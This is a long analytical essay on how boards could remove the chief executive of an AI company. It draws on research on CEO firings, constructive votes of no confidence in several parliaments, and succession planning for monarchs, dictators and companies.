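*Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?* (Taylor, 2010) asks whether boards fire so few chief executives because most are good enough or because directors are reluctant to fire them. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a magazine of the business school where Taylor worked, he took departures between 1970 and 2006 from the Forbes list of executive pay and read *Wall Street Journal* stories to decide which were firings. He counted a departure as a firing if no death, illness or new job explained it. By this measure, boards fired about 2% of chief executives a year.

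In Taylor's model, a board starts out unsure of a chief executive's ability and learns about it from profits and other signals. Each year it either keeps that person or hires a successor whose ability is also uncertain. The rarer firings are in the data, the more a firing has to cost for the model to match them. Taylor found that boards behaved as if a firing cost $1.3 billion. Only about $300 million of this was a real cost to the company, from severance pay, search fees and upheaval. The other $1 billion was a private cost to directors that shareholders did not share. The model predicts that without this private cost, boards would fire 13% of chief executives a year and shareholder value would rise by 3%.

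The dollar amounts are imprecise, since Taylor's own summary gives the total only as "at least $200 million", but it also attributes most of the cost to entrenchment. If the same ratio applied to the first example above, the directors would treat a real disruption of 20 as if it were about 87, and would want to be 92% sure that a removal would hold.

Removing a chief executive can hurt directors personally, partly through the stress of a change at the top and the loss of an ally. Directors can also lose their seats. After Hewlett-Packard's board forced out its chief executive, Mark Hurd, over ethics violations, his successor asked for directors to volunteer to resign, according to Fortune's *Should more CEOs be fired?* (2011). *A Theory of Corporate Boards and Forced CEO Turnover* models a chief executive who can punish a director who votes for dismissal and loses. This gives a director with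 doubts about the leader a reason to keep quiet until enough colleagues seem to share them.

Taylor didn't observe the private cost directly but inferred it as the amount his model needs, beyond the real cost, to explain why firings are so rare. His estimate would therefore be lower if he had missed some firings. Jenter and Lewellen (2020), in *Performance-induced CEO turnover*, give reason to think that studies like his do miss some, because both the board and the chief executive usually want a departure to look voluntary. They assumed that departures at the best-performing tenth of companies had nothing to do with performance, and attributed any higher rate elsewhere to worse results. Total departures rose from around 8% a year in the top tenth to around 18% in the bottom tenth. On this basis, poor performance caused 38% of all departures. A second method, which allows for some performance-related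 departures even in the top tenth, gives 55%. Earlier studies, which sorted departures into forced and voluntary ones, had typically classed 13% to 21% as forced.

| Study | Chief executives covered | What it counts | Share per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | Large US companies, 1970–2006 | Firings inferred from news stories | About 2% |
| Remesal | US listed companies, appointed 1993–2013 | Dismissals for poor results, inferred from a model | 1.2% |
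| Jenter and Lewellen | US listed companies, 1993–2011 | Departures that better results would have prevented | 4.4% or 6.4%, depending on the method |
| Lyman | North American listed companies, 1994–2019 | Forced departures, identified mainly from news and age | About 3% |

Jenter and Lewellen's rates are the highest partly because they include people who quit before the board acted. But a board that quietly persuades a failing leader to retire has still used its power, and Taylor's 2% probably understates how often this happens. Remesal also estimates that replacing a chief executive costs 3.4% of the company's assets in total, only about half of Taylor's estimate.

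Taylor's result for the larger half of the S&P 500, where the private cost was close to zero, may matter more for a leading AI company than his average. He suggests that directors of big companies are more visible and care more about their public reputations. If the same is true of AI companies, disruption and the risk of a reversal may hold their directors back more than friendship with the leader does. Appointing more independent directors might then achieve little. Even across his whole sample, Lyman found that replacing a chief executive was only about 15% more costly for the least independent boards than for the most independent.

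All four studies mainly concern leaders who do badly for shareholders. A chief executive who is dangerous and highly profitable is harder to remove, because the board has to give up profits it can see. Good results may protect leaders less than they used to. The Conference Board's *CEO Departures Are Rising, Even at Strong-Performing Companies* (2025) found that annual CEO turnover rose from 7% to 12% in the better-performing three quarters of the S&P 500, compared with 14% in the bottom quarter, but many of these changes were planned successions. Ewen's *CEO exits due to misconduct have doubled compared to 2024* (2026) suggests that boards are also readier to act on conduct, though misconduct usually gives them a specific event to cite.

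### Caution and concealment

Making removal easier could also make leaders behave worse. Taylor suggested that if boards remove chief executives too quickly, new ones will take fewer risks and fewer talented people will want the job. He also allowed that shareholders might sensibly accept some entrenchment to attract a good leader. In a related model, from *Managerial Entrenchment, Reputation Building and the Optimality of Short-Term Projects*, managers choose short-term projects to protect their jobs. At an AI company, that could mean neglecting safety research that takes years to produce results.

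Whether a board removes leaders for poor ability or for bad luck probably depends on whose disapproval it fears. *Governance and CEO Turnover* (Fisman, Khurana and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes what directors risk by opposing the chief executive from what they risk by opposing shareholders. Shareholders may mistake bad luck for bad leadership, and a board that fears them will then dismiss leaders who were merely unlucky. Directors are freer to judge a leader's ability when they can ignore shareholders.

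Fisman and colleagues compared large US companies between 1994 and 2007, using takeover defences as a measure of insulation from shareholders. At the more insulated companies, fired leaders had performed better before their dismissal than those fired elsewhere, and the leaders whom boards kept also performed better. Both findings fit the idea that insulated boards reacted less to bad luck. Takeover defences are a rough measure, since they can protect the chief executive as well as the board. Fisman and colleagues also accept that entrenchment is harmful on average. Their results still suggest that a company can reduce harmful caution by protecting the board from outside pressure, without making the leader harder to dismiss.

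A star AI executive may also have less to fear from dismissal than most executives. Taylor cites research finding that when fired chief executives went on to run another company, it was 90% smaller. Altman, however, had a job waiting at Microsoft within three days of being fired. A leader with such options has little reason to be too cautious, but the threat of dismissal also deters them less.

Concealment is the more serious problem for safety. A leader who expects to lose the job over bad news has a reason to hide that news from the board. Adams and Ferreira (2007), cited by Fisman and colleagues, argue that entrenched chief executives share more information with their directors. But protection from removal doesn't guarantee openness. OpenAI's directors complained that information was withheld from them by a leader they proved unable to remove.

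A board can respond by treating a reported problem much more leniently than a hidden one, but this works only if the board has sources of information other than the leader. Generous severance pay may also help, and Shleifer and Vishny mention it as a way to make leaders less eager to entrench themselves. Severance pay weakens the threat of removal somewhat, but a company could withhold it from a leader who had hidden safety problems from the board.

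### Losses that nobody can estimate

For a rare catastrophe, L is a small probability multiplied by an enormous harm. Suppose the harm is 10,000 on the scale used above, and the directors put its probability at 1% if the leader stays. Then L is 100, and with the original costs they need a 50% chance that a removal will hold. They need a 73% chance if the true probability of catastrophe is 0.5%, but only a 31% chance if it is 2%. The directors can't use the company's record to determine which probability is right, because the catastrophe has not happened.

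Boards find it hard to judge leaders even from profits, which they see every quarter. Lyman estimates that about 40% of a board's initial uncertainty about a chief executive's quality remains after 15 years. Jenter and Lewellen found that boards react mainly to the last three or four years of results, and that new results affect their views almost equally throughout at least the chief executive's first ten years.

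Directors don't need a precise figure, though. If removing a leader does little damage to the company, wrongly dismissing a harmless one does less damage too, so a rough estimate may be good enough. Directors can also act on things they can check, such as whether the leader told them the truth about a safety review. If the leader lied, they still wouldn't know how large the harm would be, but they would have reason to think it more likely.

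A very large guess creates the opposite problem. If the directors put L at 10,000 and leave the other numbers alone, they should act even when the chance of success is below 1%. That would justify almost any hopeless attempt. The mistake is to hold R at 60. After a failed removal, the leader may face a friendlier board, and the people who cared most about safety may be gone, so the attempt itself can make a catastrophe more likely. R then grows along with L. If the two are equal, the condition becomes

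q > 1/2 + D/(2L)

and the board needs better than even odds however terrible the catastrophe would be. Directors who fear the worst therefore have the most reason to prepare before they vote.

The rule also assumes that a successful removal ends the danger. But a successor would face the same investors and competitors and might make many of the same choices. If the expected loss is 100 under the current leader and 50 under the successor, a successful removal reduces it by only 50. With the original costs, the required probability rises from 0.5 to 0.73. Directors can't estimate the benefit of a removal if they vote before they know who will take over.

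## Votes of no confidence that must name a successor

In several democracies, members of parliament can remove the head of government only by electing a replacement in the same vote. Political scientists call this a *constructive vote of no confidence*. Members who support such a motion know who will take over, whereas company directors often dismiss a chief executive without knowing who the successor will be.

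In an ordinary no-confidence vote, members decide only whether the government stays or goes, and in many parliaments a majority of the votes cast is enough. Hazan (2015), in *Legislative Coalition Breaking*, points out that a vote of two to one could in theory bring the government down. A constructive vote needs a majority of all members, and that majority must agree on a successor. A government that nearly everyone opposes can therefore survive if its opponents can't settle on a successor.

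### Weimar and Article 67

West Germany adopted the rule in 1949 in light of the experience of the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy from 1919 until Hitler took power in 1933. Under the Weimar constitution, the chancellor had to resign if the Reichstag, the parliament, passed a motion of no confidence. After the election of July 1932, the Nazis and the Communists together held more than half the seats, enough to bring down any cabinet, though they would never have formed one together. According to Soroka (2025), in *The Institution of the Vote of no Confidence in European Countries*, German legal thinkers had worked out a remedy while the republic still existed, under which the president would not have to dismiss a chancellor if parliament voted him out without offering an alternative.

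Historians object that such votes rarely ended Weimar's governments. The republic had about twenty cabinets in fourteen years, and a formal vote in the Reichstag ended only two or three of them. Most fell because a coalition party walked out or the president withdrew his support. The last cabinet with a majority in parliament broke up in March 1930 in a quarrel over unemployment insurance. President Hindenburg dropped the next chancellor, Heinrich Brüning, in 1932. Some chancellors probably resigned because they expected to lose a vote, so the formal count understates the threat. Even so, requiring a constructive vote could only have kept these chancellors in office, without giving them a majority to pass laws.

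Under Article 67 of the 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, the Bundestag can express no confidence in the chancellor only by electing a successor with a majority of its members. The president must then appoint that person. At least 48 hours must pass between the motion and the vote, so that a chancellor can't be removed by surprise when many members are away. Members vote by secret ballot, and the Bundestag's own rules require a quarter of them to back the motion before it goes on the agenda. Removal and replacement are combined in a single resolution. In 1982, the Bundestag passed one that withdrew confidence from the chancellor, elected a successor and asked the president to dismiss the old chancellor, so the office was never vacant.

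### How seven countries wrote the rule

Hazan counts seven countries with a constructive vote. Pehl adds Thailand, Georgia and Papua New Guinea in *The Debate on the Constructive Vote of No Confidence in India*. All seven on Hazan's list require a majority of all members, but they differ in how easily members can bring a motion.

| Country and year of adoption | Who can propose a motion | Wait before the vote | Other conditions |
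|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1949 | A quarter of members | At least 48 hours | Secret ballot |
| Spain, 1978 | A tenth of members | At least 5 days | Those who sign a failed motion cannot sign another in the same session |
| Hungary, 1989–90 | A fifth of members | 3 to 8 days | Parliament withdraws confidence from the prime minister personally |
| Slovenia, 1991 | 10 of 90 members | At least 48 hours | Electing a new prime minister in itself removes the old one |
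| Belgium, 1993 | Any member | 48 hours | A majority can also vote without naming a successor, at the risk of an early election |
| Poland, 1997 | 46 of 460 members | At least 7 days | After a failed motion, a 3-month wait unless 115 members sign |
| Israel, 2001, stricter from 2014 | Any party group, though small ones only a few times a session | 5 days | Since 2014, a complete alternative government |

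Belgium has the most flexible version. If an absolute majority of the chamber votes against the government and names a successor, the king appoints that person. If the majority names nobody, the king may dissolve the chamber, so members who can't agree on a replacement may have to stand for re-election. When a government asks for a vote of confidence and loses, the chamber has three days to propose a new prime minister.

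Israel tightened its rule in two steps after a disastrous ordinary no-confidence vote in March 1990. Labor, which was governing in coalition with Likud, the other main party, secretly arranged an alternative majority and helped bring the government down by 60 votes to 55. But it failed to form a government of its own. Both parties competed for the support of smaller ones for nearly three months, until Likud put together a majority of 61 and governed until the next election two years later. Israelis remember the episode as the "stinky trick". It looks much like what happened at OpenAI in November 2023, when a valid vote also ended with the ousted side back in charge and its opponents out.

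From 2001, members of Israel's parliament had to name someone who had agreed to try to form a government. That person had 28 days, which the president could extend to 42, and if they failed, there was an election. Hazan calls this version "semi-constructive" because a successful vote didn't guarantee a new government. Since 2014, members have had to approve a whole alternative government, including its policies and the division of ministries. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, the prospective prime minister must sign the document and attach the consent of every proposed minister. Labor could not have met this requirement in 1990 because it never had the 61 votes.

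### Bonn in 1972 and 1982, Madrid in 2018

In early 1972 several deputies left Chancellor Willy Brandt's coalition because they disliked his policy of reconciliation with the Eastern bloc. The opposition Christian Democrats believed they now had enough votes to replace him with their leader, Rainer Barzel. *Willy Brandt nach dem Misstrauensvotum im Bundestag*, from German History in Documents and Images, reports that Barzel needed 249 votes on 27 April and got 247. Grau's *Auf der Suche nach den fehlenden Stimmen 1972* describes how the result shocked Barzel's side. Because the ballot was secret, the party could not tell who had deserted it. Markus Wolf, East Germany's foreign intelligence chief, later wrote that his service had paid one Christian Democrat for his vote.

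Soroka interprets the vote as showing that a majority opposed Brandt but would not support Barzel. But there may not have been a majority against Brandt either, because the next day the Bundestag rejected his office's budget on a tie, 247 to 247. According to picture alliance's *Willy Brandt poses motion of confidence in 1972*, the stalemate ended when Brandt asked for a vote of confidence in September and lost it, which opened the way to an election in November that strengthened his coalition. By then, Germany had spent nearly seven months with a chancellor who lacked a reliable majority. Plöhn (2013), in *Probleme von Minderheitsregierungen*, notes that reference works differ on whether to call this a minority government.

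The 1982 attempt was better prepared. The Free Democrats, Chancellor Helmut Schmidt's junior coalition partner, fell out with him over economic policy and settled terms with the Christian Democrats before the vote. On 1 October, 256 deputies elected Helmut Kohl, seven more than he needed, with 235 against and four abstentions. Kohl took over the same day. But the Free Democrats had campaigned two years earlier as Schmidt's allies, and many Germans thought the voters should have a say. Kohl arranged to lose a confidence vote that December so he could call an election, which he won in March 1983.

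On 24 May 2018, a Spanish court found that the governing People's Party had profited from a kickback scheme. The next day the Socialists, who had fewer than a quarter of the 350 seats, filed a motion to replace Prime Minister Mariano Rajoy with their leader, Pedro Sánchez. It passed on 1 June by 180 votes to 169, with one abstention. The five Basque nationalists, who had just voted for Rajoy's budget, decided the outcome, and Sánchez promised to keep that budget.

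Soroka cites a critic, Prado, who thinks the Spanish parties used a constructive vote destructively, since they agreed on ending a corrupt government and on little else. Events partly support his view, because parliament rejected Sánchez's budget in February 2019 and he had to call an election. However, he was still prime minister after two elections that year, so a majority that agrees on little beyond removing the incumbent can evidently still choose a successor who lasts.

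### What the numbers can support

Hazan compared the five countries that adopted the constructive vote as they became democracies with five that use ordinary votes (Austria, Denmark, Norway, Portugal and Sweden). By his count, legislators in the first group brought eight constructive motions up to 2015, and four passed. Legislators in the second group brought 223 ordinary motions, and four passed. So constructive motions seem to be rarer but far more likely to succeed.

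Motions that must name a successor succeed more often, probably because a party will mostly wait to bring one until it thinks it has the votes, whereas an ordinary motion takes little effort and makes a good protest. The averages also combine countries with very different results. Austria accounts for 166 of the 223 ordinary motions and passed none of them, while Denmark has had three since 1901 and passed all three. Hazan did not find that stricter rules went with fewer motions within either group. With so few cases, a handful of new ones can change the results. Spain had passed none of two motions when he wrote, and one of six by 2023.

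The two countries that switched when they were already stable democracies should be more informative, because each can be compared with its own past. In Israel, members brought 698 ordinary motions in about five decades, and one passed. They then brought 588 under the semi-constructive rule between 2003 and 2013, and none passed, so having to name a candidate did not stop them from using motions as protest. Whether Israeli governments became more stable depends on how one measures turnover. Belgian governments became clearly more stable after 1993, but it is hard to credit the new voting rule for this. Before the change, members of parliament had brought only three no-confidence motions since 1945 and passed none, and the same reform made the country a federation.

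Lento and Hazan (2022), in *The vote of no confidence*, offer a better way to describe the rules by scoring 14 countries separately on how hard it is to bring a motion and how hard it is to pass one. Belgium, for example, makes motions easy to bring and hard to pass. Separate scores help in studying what the successor requirement does by itself, because countries tend to combine it with waiting periods and signature thresholds. Tuttnauer and Hazan (2024), in *Government–Opposition Relations and the Vote of No-Confidence*, found that among 59 opposition parties in 16 countries, those facing stricter no-confidence rules at either stage voted against the government on legislation less often. This is a correlation, and countries with a cooperative political culture may have chosen stricter rules.

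Rubabshi-Shitrit and Hasson, in *Government Termination and Government Stability*, propose a more direct test. If the constructive vote works as intended, governments subject to it should finish their terms more often and change coalition partners less often. Rubabshi-Shitrit and Hasson warn that a stable government need not be an effective one. Their comparison also has a selection problem, since most of these countries adopted the rule while emerging from dictatorship and a few adopted it because they feared instability. Scholars still disagree about whether German governments lasted because of Article 67 or because Germany had few, disciplined parties.

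Counting no-confidence votes may miss the rule's main effect. Hazan and Tuttnauer observe in *Government-Opposition Dynamics and the Constructive Vote of No-Confidence* that parliamentary government works largely through the anticipation of a vote. The statistics therefore can't establish that the rule makes governments last. But the rule does, by its own terms, prevent a majority from creating a vacancy it can't fill.

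### Governments that nobody supports

Pehl opposes the constructive vote for India, where reformers have proposed it repeatedly since the early 1990s. Parliament voted out three Indian prime ministers in that decade, in 1990, 1997 and 1999. Each lost a confidence vote that his own government had called after its allies deserted it. A rule about no-confidence motions would have saved none of them unless India had also changed what happens when a government loses a confidence vote. Germany had a similar gap in 1966, when Chancellor Ludwig Erhard fell without a constructive vote after his coalition partner left.

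Pehl's larger worry is accountability. The Indian parliament had members from 38 parties in 2009. To replace the prime minister under a constructive rule, 21 opposition parties, some independents and a defecting coalition partner would have had to agree on one person, although many of them had never worked together. Pehl thinks this would have made removal almost impossible. The bargaining over a candidate would also happen in private, while some of the participants still sat in the government they were planning to replace. He strongly advises against adopting the rule.

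The opposite side's best example is the Czech Republic. In March 2009, halfway through the Czech presidency of the Council of the European Union, 101 deputies voted out the government of Mirek Topolánek. In *Constructive Motion of No Confidence as a Tool for Parliamentary Control*, Just (2015) doubts that the same 101 could have agreed on anything else. Jiří Paroubek, who had initiated the vote, said within days that his party did not want to join a replacement government. Under a constructive rule, Paroubek would have had to name a successor in the motion, and Topolánek would probably have survived.

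This may not have been better. The constitutional lawyer Zdeněk Koudelka, whom Just quotes, argues that Topolánek would have stayed in office only to watch a hostile majority defeat his bills and pass its own. Vernon Bogdanor, a British constitutional scholar, likewise warns that the rule makes weak governments more likely. In Poland, prime ministers have stayed on leading minority cabinets after their coalitions collapsed. The rule protects such leaders when their opponents agree on removing them but not on a successor, but it does not give the leaders any more support.

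### The same rule for a company board

A company could adopt the rule in one sentence: the board may dismiss the chief executive only by a resolution, passed by a majority of all directors, that appoints a named successor who has accepted the post in writing. Requiring a majority of all directors is worthwhile even without the successor rule, because three votes can otherwise be enough to dismiss a chief executive on a Delaware board of seven.

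The rule belongs in the charter rather than the bylaws. At many companies the directors can amend the bylaws themselves, so a majority could delete the rule and dismiss the chief executive at the same meeting. Delaware courts have also refused to enforce bylaws that would make directors act against their duties, and they might refuse to enforce one that kept a dishonest executive in place because nobody had agreed to succeed him. A charter provision would be more likely to hold up in court, though it could still be challenged.

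The case for the rule depends on four claims:

1. Much of the damage after a dismissal comes from uncertainty about who is in charge.
2. Directors who must name a successor will look for one before they vote, and will drop the attempt if they find nobody.
3. The person they name will defend the decision and stay in the post.
4. Staff, investors and suppliers will accept a new leader more readily than a vacancy.

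If all of this is true, boards will attempt fewer removals, but more of the attempts will hold.

Having a successor ready did not prevent the collapses at Market Basket and OpenAI. Market Basket's directors installed two co-chief executives in June 2014 on the day they dismissed Arthur Demoulas, and the workers walked out anyway. OpenAI's board also had an interim leader ready. Employees at both companies knew who the new leaders were and wanted the old one back, so uncertainty about who was in charge cannot have been the main cause.

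### Finding a candidate in secret

Deputies who plan to remove a leader don't need complete secrecy. The Free Democrats broke publicly with Schmidt two weeks before the vote, and Rajoy had a week to save himself, but neither leader could dismiss the deputies who were about to vote against him. Spain's constitution also bars a prime minister from dissolving parliament while a motion of no confidence is pending.

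A chief executive with enough shares or allies can replace directors, so a leak can end an attempt at removal. In the earlier example on credible threats, the expected loss was 100 if the leader stayed and 50 under a successor, disruption added 20, and a failed removal added another 60. Suppose that a removal has an 80% chance of holding with an accepted successor and a 60% chance without one. The total expected loss is then 92 with an accepted successor and 114 without one, compared with 100 if the board does nothing.

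To get an acceptance, though, the directors have to approach people. If somebody tells the leader, and the leader has the directors removed before they can vote, the company faces the danger and the added loss together, 160 in all. With a probability ℓ of a leak, the expected loss becomes

92 + 68ℓ

which passes 100 when ℓ is about 12%. If each person they approach has one chance in twenty of talking, the directors can afford to ask two people but not three. The inputs are invented, and a board with a more discreet circle could ask more. But the calculation shows why a rule that raises the odds of success can still leave a board worse off.

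A company that copies the successor requirement should therefore also copy the Spanish protection by freezing the board's membership while a motion is pending. The freeze would have to bind shareholders as well as directors, since a controlling shareholder poses the greatest threat. Germany's 48-hour interval gives absent members of the Bundestag time to return, but copying it without a freeze would be dangerous because a company's leader could use the time to change who votes.

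### A successor who can say no

Under a constructive rule, anyone whose support the directors need can veto the removal. Small parties have used this kind of leverage openly. The five Basque deputies who could have saved Rajoy in 2018 got the budget they wanted, and the smaller Israeli parties set off something like an auction for their support in 1990.

A candidate for chief executive could ask for money or a seat on the board, which a company can usually accept. At an AI company, the candidate might also refuse to serve unless the directors dropped the safety demands that had set them against the old leader. The directors would then have to choose between keeping a leader they distrust and giving up those demands to get a new one. Candidates from inside the company are especially likely to set this condition if they helped to build the product that the demands concern.

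The leader can strengthen the veto in advance by promoting deputies who would refuse to step in, or by keeping capable ones away from the board. Shleifer and Vishny describe this kind of entrenchment, and a successor requirement would give leaders more reason to do it. Directors could get around it by appointing an outsider or one of themselves, but a director who would become chief executive has a personal interest in the vote. In a parliament the candidate can vote too, which seldom matters among several hundred members. One vote matters more on a board of seven, so the charter could bar both the chief executive and the candidate from voting while still requiring four votes. Four of the other five directors would then have to agree, which is a demanding test but would reassure anyone who suspects a coup.

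A successor who accepts the job before the vote may also change sides after it, as Murati did. Kohl could not have handed the chancellorship back to Schmidt without another vote in the Bundestag, and a company's rules can likewise require another vote before a successor hands the job back to the ousted leader.

### When no candidate will do

If the directors can't find a successor, the leader stays. A parliament can tolerate this, though it is unpleasant, because a government without a majority has trouble passing laws or a budget. A chief executive needs far fewer votes, so he can keep hiring people, directing research and deciding what the board hears, even if the directors disapprove for months. The delay costs money if they want to remove him for poor results. If they want to remove him because of a danger, the company remains exposed to it, and he may learn that they tried to replace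 him and failed. The directors can still halt a release or take away some of his powers if the company's rules let them do so without naming a successor.

Parliaments can also break a deadlock by calling an election, which boards cannot do. The Belgian version could be adapted for a company whose directors answer to a trust or foundation. A majority of directors could dismiss the chief executive without naming a successor, but all the directors would then have to stand for reappointment within, say, 60 days. They would use this route only if they thought the leader worse than a vacancy and expected the trust or foundation to agree. However, where investors elect some of the directors, they would get an early chance to punish them. Dismissing a chief executive is also already hard on directors personally, which seems to make many of them too cautious, and this rule would make it harder. Exempting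 only dismissals over safety might avoid this, but a board with other reasons for dismissing a leader would then have a strong incentive to present them as safety concerns.

A more basic doubt is whether boards have the problem that the constructive vote was meant to solve. Weimar's parties wanted opposite things, and Pehl's 21 opposition parties could hardly have sat in one cabinet. Four or five directors who agree that a chief executive must go can probably agree on a replacement if they try. Boards that fail to name one have usually run out of time or never looked. For them the rule would mostly be a duty to prepare, and a company can impose that duty directly, without keeping the leader in office when directors deadlock over a successor.

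### Votes that bind only those who stay

Kohl had the support of 256 elected deputies and still felt he needed an election. In Hungary in 2009, Prime Minister Ferenc Gyurcsány arranged his own succession by having his party propose a constructive vote for his economy minister, Gordon Bajnai. The vote was lawful, but the main opposition party, which was far ahead in the polls, called it illegitimate. By comparison, four directors whom neither the staff nor the public chose have very little authority. Naming a successor in their resolution shows that the four of them agree, which may not matter to employees.

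A trust or foundation could lend some authority by confirming the successor before the announcement. Its members would have to hear the evidence first, though, and telling more people makes a leak more likely.

The state also backs a parliament's decision. An official who dislikes the new chancellor can resign, but the finance ministry keeps operating and people go on paying their taxes. OpenAI's employees could have moved to Microsoft within weeks, taking with them most of what made the company valuable. A constructive vote settles who holds an office, but the new leader of an AI laboratory can do little unless the people who train the models keep working, and a valid resolution can't oblige them to.

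Israel's current rule, which requires the consent of every proposed minister, suggests a partial answer. A board could be required to get written acceptances from a small team, such as a new chief executive and a head of research, so that staff would learn on the first day that someone they work for had agreed to stay. Each signature would make the removal less likely to be reversed but would also increase the risk of a leak, and in the example above the directors could approach only two people in total.

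### An interim leader instead

A less strict rule would let the board name an interim leader who has agreed to run the company for perhaps three to six months. An interim leader is easier to find because the directors can pick one of themselves or a retired executive, and a candidate for a short appointment has less bargaining power. The board can then search openly for a permanent chief executive, rather than committing the company for years to whichever candidate it was willing to approach in secret.

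The drawback of an interim appointment is that it looks reversible. Employees who want the old leader back have a reason to press for his return while the post is open, and the interim leader may wonder which side will be in charge in three months. Israel's 2001 law had a similar weakness, because the person named in the motion still had to assemble a government. Hazan thinks the law left room for a milder repeat of what happened in 1990. The Knesset closed the gap in 2014.

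The softer version still seems better for most AI companies, because the strict one gives so much power to a single candidate and to anyone who leaks. The softer version would need the safeguards that OpenAI lacked in 2023: an interim leader who has read the evidence before accepting, and a ban on rehiring the dismissed leader. Directors would still have to confide in at least one person before they vote, unless the company had chosen an interim leader, and that person had agreed to serve, long before anyone quarrelled with the current leader.

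## Succession rules and interim leaders

A company can decide who takes over long before anyone wants to remove the leader. The directors then don't have to approach candidates in secret during a dispute, which mostly removes the risk of a leak, a major drawback of the constructive vote. Delaware law allows this. Under section 142 of its General Corporation Law, a company fills a vacant office as its bylaws provide, and the board chooses only if the bylaws have no rule.

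A *designated successor* is a person or office chosen in advance to take over immediately when the leader leaves, as the US vice-president does. An order of succession by office lists who comes next if that successor is unavailable. If the vice-presidency is also vacant, the Speaker of the House is next, followed by the president pro tempore of the Senate and then the cabinet secretaries. Because the list is of offices, nobody has to update it when an officeholder leaves. An interim leader serves only until the board finds a permanent one. A search plan specifies who will look for a new leader, what kind of person they want and when they must finish, without naming a successor.

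A company can use all of these together. Its head of operations might become interim leader on the day the chief executive leaves, with two other office-holders next in line, while a committee of directors follows a five-month search plan. In November 2023, OpenAI's board had lined up only an interim leader, so it had to find another over a weekend.

### The crown-prince problem

Leaders have good reasons to resist such plans. In *The Problem of Successorship in Dictatorial Régimes*, John Herz (1952) described a dilemma that political scientists now call the crown-prince problem. If a dictator names no heir, his followers don't know whom to support when he dies and may start fighting over the succession while he is still alive, but naming an heir creates a rival. Gordon Tullock described the danger more explicitly in *Autocracy* (1987): the heir gains if the ruler dies early, and officials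 who expect the heir to rule soon have a reason to start pleasing him.

A little arithmetic shows when an heir will wait. Let h be the chance that he is still the heir when the throne falls vacant, d the discount he applies because he has to wait, and p the chance that a plot would succeed if he tried one today. If a failed plot leaves him with nothing, he does better to wait when

dh > p

Suppose an heir's plot has even odds of success (p = 0.5) and waiting reduces the throne's value to him by a fifth (d = 0.8). He will wait if h, his chance of inheriting if he does, is above about 0.63. A ruler who drops every heir that looks too strong lowers h and may provoke the plot he was trying to prevent. An heir whose place doesn't depend on the ruler's favour is safer for both of them. That is the usual argument for primogeniture, under which the eldest son inherits. The son keeps his place by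 right, and he will probably outlive his father, while a brother close to the ruler's age may not.

### Evidence from kings and dictators

Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell (2014) tested this argument in *Delivering Stability*, using data on 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. They compared states that practised primogeniture with states that elected their kings or used another order of succession. Monarchs under primogeniture were less likely to be deposed. By 1801 every European monarchy had either adopted primogeniture or fallen to foreign enemies.

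States did not adopt primogeniture at random, though, and a dynasty strong enough to impose it on the nobility was probably hard to depose anyway. In *Leader Succession and Civil War* (2020), Kokkonen and Sundell addressed part of this problem by studying monarchs who died naturally, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with politics. Across 28 states and 800 years, successions substantially raised the risk of civil war, but less so where the throne was hereditary. Because the timing of the deaths was close to random but the choice of succession rule was not, the study is better evidence that successions are dangerous than that primogeniture makes them safer.

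Few modern dictatorships are hereditary, but many have constitutional rules for replacing the leader. *Countering Coups* (Frantz and Stein 2017) collected such rules for dictatorships since the Second World War and found fewer coup attempts where a succession rule existed. Frantz and Stein think a rule gives ambitious insiders a reason to wait and makes it harder for plotters to agree on a plan. *Winning the Game of Thrones* (Meng 2021) looked at constitutions in sub-Saharan Africa after independence and found that countries with formal succession rules were more likely to transfer power peacefully. Both results are correlations, and a regime that already follows its own rules is more likely to write one about succession.

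These studies define success differently, which matters when applying them to a company. Kokkonen and Sundell, and Frantz and Stein, count it as a success when a ruler stays in power. A body that can remove a leader wants nearly the opposite, because its power is of little use if succession rules make the leader safer from it. Meng's outcome, a peaceful transfer of power, and the finding on civil wars are much closer to what an AI company needs.

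The mechanism applies to companies better than the numbers do. People fight less over a vacancy when they know who will fill it, and a successor is steadier when the leader can't revoke the succession. Primogeniture is useless to a company because it secures certainty at the risk of an incompetent heir. A prince who plots and fails may be executed, while a deputy who complains to the board and isn't believed loses a job, and at an AI company can probably find another within a week. So p matters less to a corporate heir, and leaders have some reason to expect disloyalty.

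A leader may see a capable deputy who talks to the directors as disloyal, but that deputy gives the board information that doesn't come from the leader. Having the deputy ready also makes a removal less disruptive and more likely to last. Since the drawbacks of having an heir fall mostly on the leader and the benefits go mostly to the body that can remove the leader, a company that leaves succession planning to its chief executive will probably get too little of it.

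### Planned, forced and accidental exits

Studies of companies are more directly relevant, provided one accounts for how the chief executive left. Planned exits tend to happen when a company is doing well and has a successor waiting, while forced exits tend to happen during trouble that would hurt results whoever took over. Sudden deaths and illnesses come closest to an experiment, because the state of the company usually didn't cause them.

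Gary Ballinger and Jeremy Marcel's *The Use of an Interim CEO During Succession Episodes and Firm Performance* (2010) is probably the best-known study of interim leaders. It compares listed companies that appointed an interim chief executive with companies that went straight to a permanent one. The companies with interim chiefs performed worse and were more likely to fail in the long run, especially if the interim chief was not the chair of the board.

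Boards mostly use interim leaders when an exit is abrupt and they have nobody ready, so some of the damage must come from whatever caused the exit rather than from the interim leader. Comparing interim leaders with permanent successors is also a bit unfair, because a board without a successor ready would otherwise have to leave the job vacant or rush its choice. These objections don't explain the result on chairs as easily. A chair already knows the directors and the reasons for the change, and staff may find it harder to treat a chair as a placeholder.

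Interim leaders who want the permanent job may try to make the company look more successful than it is. *Passing Probation* (Chen et al., 2015) found that interim chief executives tended to inflate their companies' reported earnings, and that those who did so had better chances of promotion. An interim leader at an AI company might similarly release an impressive model a few weeks too early.

Illness gives a cleaner measure of what a company loses when its leader is suddenly absent. *Do CEOs Matter?* (Morten Bennedsen, Francisco Pérez-González and Daniel Wolfenzon, 2020) studied Danish companies whose chief executives went into hospital. It compared each company with itself under the same leader, which avoids the problem that good companies attract good leaders. Profitability fell while the leader was away, but the illness of other senior executives had no similar effect. The losses were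 larger in growing companies and in industries that depend on skilled people, and AI laboratories fit both descriptions fairly well. The study concludes that contingency plans are valuable, but it did not measure how much of the loss a plan would prevent.

Investors seem to think that leaders matter, and more than they used to. In *Shareholder Perceptions of the Changing Impact of CEOs* (2017), Timothy Quigley, Craig Crossland and Robert Campbell studied 240 sudden deaths of chief executives at US listed companies between 1950 and 2009, and found that share prices moved more after deaths in the later decades than in the earlier ones. They measured the size of the movement in either direction, and some of the deaths were good news for shareholders, so the trend doesn't mean that investors increasingly regret losing their chief executives.

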